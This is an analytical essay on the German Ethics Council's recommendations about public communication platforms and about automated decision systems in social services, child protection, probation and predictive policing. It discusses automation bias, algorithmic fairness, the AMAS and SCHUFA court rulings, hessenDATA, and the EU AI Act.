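In recommendation 10, the Council suggested a European communication infrastructure under public responsibility, with no commercial interest in keeping people online. It would not be an extension of public broadcasting, and a public foundation could run it to keep it at a distance from the state. The Council hoped that such a platform would also push private companies to become more compatible with democracy.

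The recommendation is only to consider this, although in the general part of the opinion the German Ethics Council sees "a pressing need" for independent public communication platforms. The two passages can be read as consistent if the need is urgent but the form of the platforms is still open. However, a government that wanted to do nothing could cite the weaker wording.

There is no sign that the EU or Germany is building a platform of this kind. The European Commission (2026) posts its news from its own server on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers that exchange messages, but that server does not give citizens a public place to talk to each other.

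A new platform would struggle to attract people whose friends are all elsewhere, and without users it would put no pressure on private companies. Interoperability, which the Council calls for in general terms, could help by letting people switch between systems easily. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to interoperate with competitors on request, but does not require this of social networks.

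A foundation might keep ministers out of daily decisions, but it would not remove the moderation dilemma. The Council points out that fundamental rights primarily protect citizens against the state. A public platform would therefore probably have less freedom than a private one to remove lawful abuse, and abuse that silences people on Facebook might silence them there too.

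## Automated decisions in social services and policing

Jobseekers cannot switch to another employment office the way users can leave a platform they dislike. Public authorities also have powers that platforms lack, such as taking a child into care. Many authorities now use automated decision-making (ADM) systems, software that makes official decisions or prepares them, for example by giving a person a risk score. These systems were still rare in Germany when the Deutscher Ethikrat examined them in 2023, so many of its examples come from abroad.

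### How advice becomes a decision

Most of these systems only make recommendations, but the Council describes how officials come to follow them without checking. Once the software has proved reliable overall, officials get used to it, and its score becomes the normal outcome of a case. Officials who depart from the score must investigate further and write down their reasons, which can take a lot of work in a complicated case, whereas agreeing takes none. Time pressure and the fear of ending up in court also encourage them to accept it. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology in the working group, called this automation bias "our particular concern", as Euro Security reported.

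The Council's main example is AMAS, a system that Austria's public employment service began developing in 2016. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, explains how it worked. AMAS used ten kinds of data, including age, sex, nationality, education, health and previous career, to calculate how likely a jobseeker was to be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. It then put the person in a group with high, medium or low chances. An adviser was supposed to discuss the result with the jobseeker before settling on a plan. The calculation left out motivation, addiction, debts and housing, so an adviser who knew about these could have good reason to disagree with the result.

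The service planned to give the most support to the middle group, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. A jobseeker's group could therefore affect whether they got an expensive training course. The Council says that advisers who moved a jobseeker to another group had to record and justify the change. Suppose AMAS rated a woman's chances as low, but her adviser thought she was unusually determined. The adviser could leave her in the low group with no effort, but would have to explain moving her up, and a supervisor might question the explanation.

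From 2014, Polish job centres used a similar system to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Staff could change the assigned profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. This fits the Council's account, although the low rate could also mean that the software was usually right.

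### AMAS in court

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020, a few months before its planned national launch. It saw no adequate legal basis for the system and thought advisers might sometimes simply adopt the score. The employment service replied that its advisers made the decisions. The Federal Administrative Court agreed, and the authority appealed.

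While the appeal was pending, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency sent banks a score for each loan applicant and left the decision to them, but the banks turned down almost everyone whose score was too low. On 7 December 2023 the court held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the bank's choice depends heavily on it. Otherwise applicants would have been left without an explanation of the score, because the agency had formally decided nothing and the bank could not explain it.

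Two weeks later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied this reasoning to AMAS. It held that the score could count as an automated decision even though advisers made the final choice, since the banks in the earlier case had also made the final choice. If the score largely determined a jobseeker's group, AMAS needed a legal basis that expressly allowed automated decisions and contained safeguards, which the employment service's own statute did not provide. Even if training and guidelines showed that advisers also considered other factors, the score could still be decisive. The court sent the case back to establish how advisers were meant to use the score.

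In September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled in favour of the employment service. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the court found that advisers had learned to assess jobseekers independently, could correct the score and always held a personal interview first. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) interprets the ruling as supporting the tool's "continued use", but the service had deleted its AMAS data in 2020, losing work worth about €2.5 million, and its head, Johannes Kopf, told the press that it would not revive the project. The Council's opinion also treats AMAS as a system in operation, although the authority had stopped it before the national launch.

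The SCHUFA test suits the Council's argument well because it depends on how much a score influences decisions in practice. However, the test is hard to apply to a system that has barely been used. The Austrian court could examine instructions and training, but according to the Council, staff start relying on the software routinely only later, once they have come to trust it.

### Making officials justify agreement

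In recommendation 2, the Council asks for technical and organisational measures that make it harder for officials to accept a machine's advice without checking it. Officials usually have to justify departing from the software's advice, and the Council suggests only examining whether they should instead have to justify following it. Under that rule, the AMAS adviser would have had to explain why she left the woman in the low group. COMPAS, a program that US courts and probation services use to predict reoffending, already carries a warning notice, but in 2023 the Council knew of no findings on whether the notice works.

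Some research indirectly supports the Council's proposal. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people followed wrong AI suggestions less often with designs that, for example, made them decide before seeing the suggestion. Participants liked the most effective designs least. Neither experiment tested the proposal itself or involved officials with heavy caseloads.

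A busy official could meet the reversed duty to justify agreeing with the score by writing a stock sentence. The kind of reason the Council has in mind, such as the official's own experience, is easy to write and hard to check. If only agreement needed reasons, officials would also find it easier to depart from the score, even when it was right. A better rule might be to have officials record their own assessment before they see the score, and then explain their final choice whether or not it matches the score.

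Automation bias may also be weaker than the Council fears. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. But the experiments tested single decisions in a survey, so they cannot show how years of routine use affect people's judgment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores reports of child abuse and neglect. A technical fault had produced some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow these than correct ones, even where overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. Staff could see other information about the family, which probably helped them notice when a score seemed wrong.

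### Scores in child protection and probation

The Deutscher Ethikrat cites many studies in which statistical forecasts were more accurate than the intuition of experienced professionals, especially in judging danger. In child protection, a youth office that misjudges the danger may leave a child with violent parents, who may injure the child, or take a child who was safe away from their family and everyday surroundings. Dutch researchers tested a Californian questionnaire with ten items on the risk of neglect and ten on the risk of abuse, and found it notably accurate.

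Probation officers also have to weigh an offender's freedom against other people's safety when deciding how closely to supervise the offender. Swiss authorities use software to sort offenders into three categories by their risk of reoffending. Low-risk offenders get no further risk assessment, an officer goes through a checklist for those with a raised risk, and a forensic psychologist examines the high-risk cases. The software's category mainly determines how closely a professional looks at the case. This seems a sensible use of scarce expertise, but if the software wrongly puts a dangerous person in the lowest category, the mistake may go unnoticed.

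Even a fairly accurate tool raises many false alarms when the danger is rare. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 families have a child at risk. The tool finds 80 of them, misses 20, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 9,900, or 990 families. Only about 1 in 13 of its 1,070 alarms is right. If an alarm leads to a visit from a social worker, 13 visits to find one child in danger may be well worth making. If it led straight to the child's removal, the office would wrongly break up about 12 families for every child it protected. A social worker who relies on intuition has the same problem with false alarms, so these figures are a reason not to act on a score alone, but little reason to reject using one.

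A tool can also make more mistakes about some groups than others (algorithmic bias). The Council reports that studies of the Allegheny tool and a similar one in New Zealand found both too imprecise, or even discriminatory, because of flaws in their data. Typical predictors include receiving welfare, being a single parent and having had earlier contact with child protection. But a malicious neighbour can cause such contact, and a family on welfare appears more often in official records than a rich family with the same problems. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the Allegheny tool on its own would have sent Black children's cases for investigation more often than white children's, by 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points in the decisions staff actually made.

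It is not always clear what would make a tool unbiased. Suppose the invented tool has the same error rates in a second group of 10,000 families, of whom 500 have a child at risk. It finds 400 of these and wrongly flags 950 other families. Safe families are equally likely to be flagged in both groups, but about 3 in 10 alarms are right in the second group, compared with 1 in 13 in the first. Adjusting the tool to make alarms equally reliable would make its error rates differ between the groups.

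The news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that the risk-scoring software COMPAS had rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be true. In its chapter on administration, the Council cites only the first, as proof of discrimination, though it concedes elsewhere in the opinion that different standards of fairness can conflict.

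The Council's other main objection is that an automated system's ready-made category can cut short the conversation between professionals and the people they help. German youth offices must normally involve parents and children in assessing a danger, and social workers often draw up a support plan together with the family. People may discover their own strengths in these talks, and the Council thinks even financial help does little lasting good if they have had no part in working out what they need. In probation, the Council fears that attention will shift from helping offenders back into society to protecting others from them.

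Two recommendations respond to this. Recommendation 1 is that the more a decision affects someone's legal position, the more officials must question the software's standard categories and consider the particular case. Recommendation 8 is that ADM systems in social services should not displace professional standards such as joint assessment and planning, and that outside interests in saving money or reducing risk should not take priority over identifying each person's needs. The second part is more demanding. AMAS was openly intended to distribute a limited budget more efficiently, and a study by the Austrian Academy of Sciences, which the Council cites, linked the system to restrictive fiscal policy. But advisers without software also have to ration training courses, and their criteria may be harder to discover.

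### Rights that cannot be offset

The Council argues that under German law each person has some unconditional claims to protection, which nobody may offset against benefits to others. Better data would not remove this limit on automated decisions. Consequences do count, for instance when an authority has to choose the mildest measure that will still work, but producing the best overall result does not by itself make a decision lawful.

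In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground. The state may not kill innocent passengers merely because more people would otherwise die. For the same reason, a youth office could not justify removing a child by calculating that removing every child above a certain score would prevent more suffering than it caused. It would have to show that this particular child was in danger.

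The Council concludes from this that only human judgement can weigh conflicting rights. That goes a little too far, since a programmer could write in an absolute prohibition and the software would follow it more reliably than a tired official. It is much harder to specify in advance what would violate a particular person's rights in unforeseen circumstances. The argument is a stronger reason to stop a score from deciding a case than to stop officials from consulting it. The Council accepts that officials may consult scores and welcomes software that supports parts of a decision.

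### Forecasting crime

Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them, so that police can prevent them. In 2023, German police mostly forecast places. PRECOBS, for example, marks areas near recent break-ins where police should expect more, because burglars often strike again soon and close by. Gerstner (2018) evaluated a trial in Baden-Württemberg and found that any effect on burglary was moderate at best. These forecasts don't name anyone, but the Council notes that a time and place often point to particular people.

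Other tools assess individuals. Since 2017 the Federal Criminal Police Office has used RADAR-iTE to rate people from the militant Salafist scene on a risk scale based on their behaviour. A wrong rating can bring an innocent person under surveillance or leave an attacker unwatched.

The Council also lists hessenDATA among the tools aimed at individuals, although its main function is to help investigators find links between people and events whose records used to be in separate systems. It does not make forecasts. Police in Hesse have used it since 2017, at first against terrorism. It runs on Gotham, a program by the US company Palantir, and connects police databases with telephone records, the contents of seized phones and information from social media.

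On 16 February 2023, a month before the opinion appeared, the Federal Constitutional Court declared the legal basis for hessenDATA unconstitutional, along with a similar provision in Hamburg. The laws did not say clearly enough how serious a threat had to be before police could run an analysis. The court treated the analysis as an intrusion in its own right, even where police had collected all the data lawfully, because combining the data can reveal new things about a person. How serious the intrusion is depends on which data and methods the law allows. For far-reaching analyses, police need concrete signs of a danger to something as important as life or liberty. The court did not ban the software, and lawmakers could write a new legal basis for it.

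Recommendation 9 is much less definite. In it, the Council asks the state to weigh risks to privacy and equal treatment carefully against the prospect of considerably better protection from crime, and calls for a broad public debate. The Council adds that a state under the rule of law could never prevent every offence. But the recommendation does not bar police from using any type of data or forecast, so a minister could defend almost any program as a careful balance.

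Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, or software that helps people assess a suspicion already based on verifiable facts about criminal activity. RADAR-iTE probably falls outside the ban because it rates what people have done.

German lawmakers have since passed various new rules on police data analysis, two of which already face constitutional complaints, according to Bäuerle (2026) in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, point out that the court had explained in detail how to make the analysis less intrusive, above all by limiting which data are included, and find it hard to understand why lawmakers have made so little use of this. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*,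 objects that police merge data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool before anyone runs a search. Botta considers this storage enough to make the laws unconstitutional, because they set no time limits or thresholds for it.

Police in several states already use such software, and bills would extend it to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. Rohrbach (2026) argues in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the bills do not resolve questions of protection against discrimination, human control and access to the courts. The law has to limit how many files police can search, because software removes the practical limit once set by officers' time.

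Police understandably want products like Palantir's because their own computer systems have grown piecemeal over many years and they are under pressure to analyse data faster, as Esposito and Egbert (2026) explain in *Palantir und digitale Souveränität*. A ready-made platform solves both problems but can leave the police dependent on its supplier. In *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, Kelber (2026) sees power moving from citizens to the state and from the state to private companies, and calls for open systems that independent experts can inspect and that are subject only to European law. The Council warned in general terms about dependence on technology, but its recommendation on policing does not mention suppliers.

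### Buying, using and challenging the software

The remaining recommendations apply to every public office. Fundamental rights bind the state, so recommendation 3 sets high standards for transparency to enable offices to rule out discrimination and give reasons for their decisions. Recommendation 4 calls for binding quality criteria, such as accuracy and freedom from bias, and for a critical look at how authorities buy software. Staff should know a system's limits and likely distortions as well as how to operate it (recommendation 5). People must be able to inspect and contest decisions effectively, if necessary through new procedures and institutions (recommendation 6).

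The AI Act turns much of this into law for uses it classes as high-risk, including many decisions about public benefits and many police tools. Pfeffer (2026) writes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that software for police data analysis usually belongs in this class. Developers must document their systems and test them for accuracy and bias. Authorities must assign trained people to oversee the systems, and the Act expressly provides that these people should be made aware of automation bias. It does not require them to justify accepting a system's output. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses of this kind.

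The Act may also not cover some of the software that worries the Council. AMAS used regression, a long-established statistical method, and Kopf remarked that one would probably use AI for the task today. A simple formula may not count as AI under the Act, although it can influence an adviser just as strongly. The GDPR applies whether or not the software counts as AI. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that people subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result, and that handing over a formula is not enough. The ruling helps with recommendation 6 only where a court accepts that the score amounted to a decision.

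Recommendation 7 calls for public awareness of the dangers and for a debate about whether an office needs a technical solution at all. Such a debate was warranted in Gladsaxe, near Copenhagen, where the municipality planned to identify children at risk by combining facts about their parents, such as unemployment, mental health, missed dental appointments and divorce. The plan was shelved after considerable protest.
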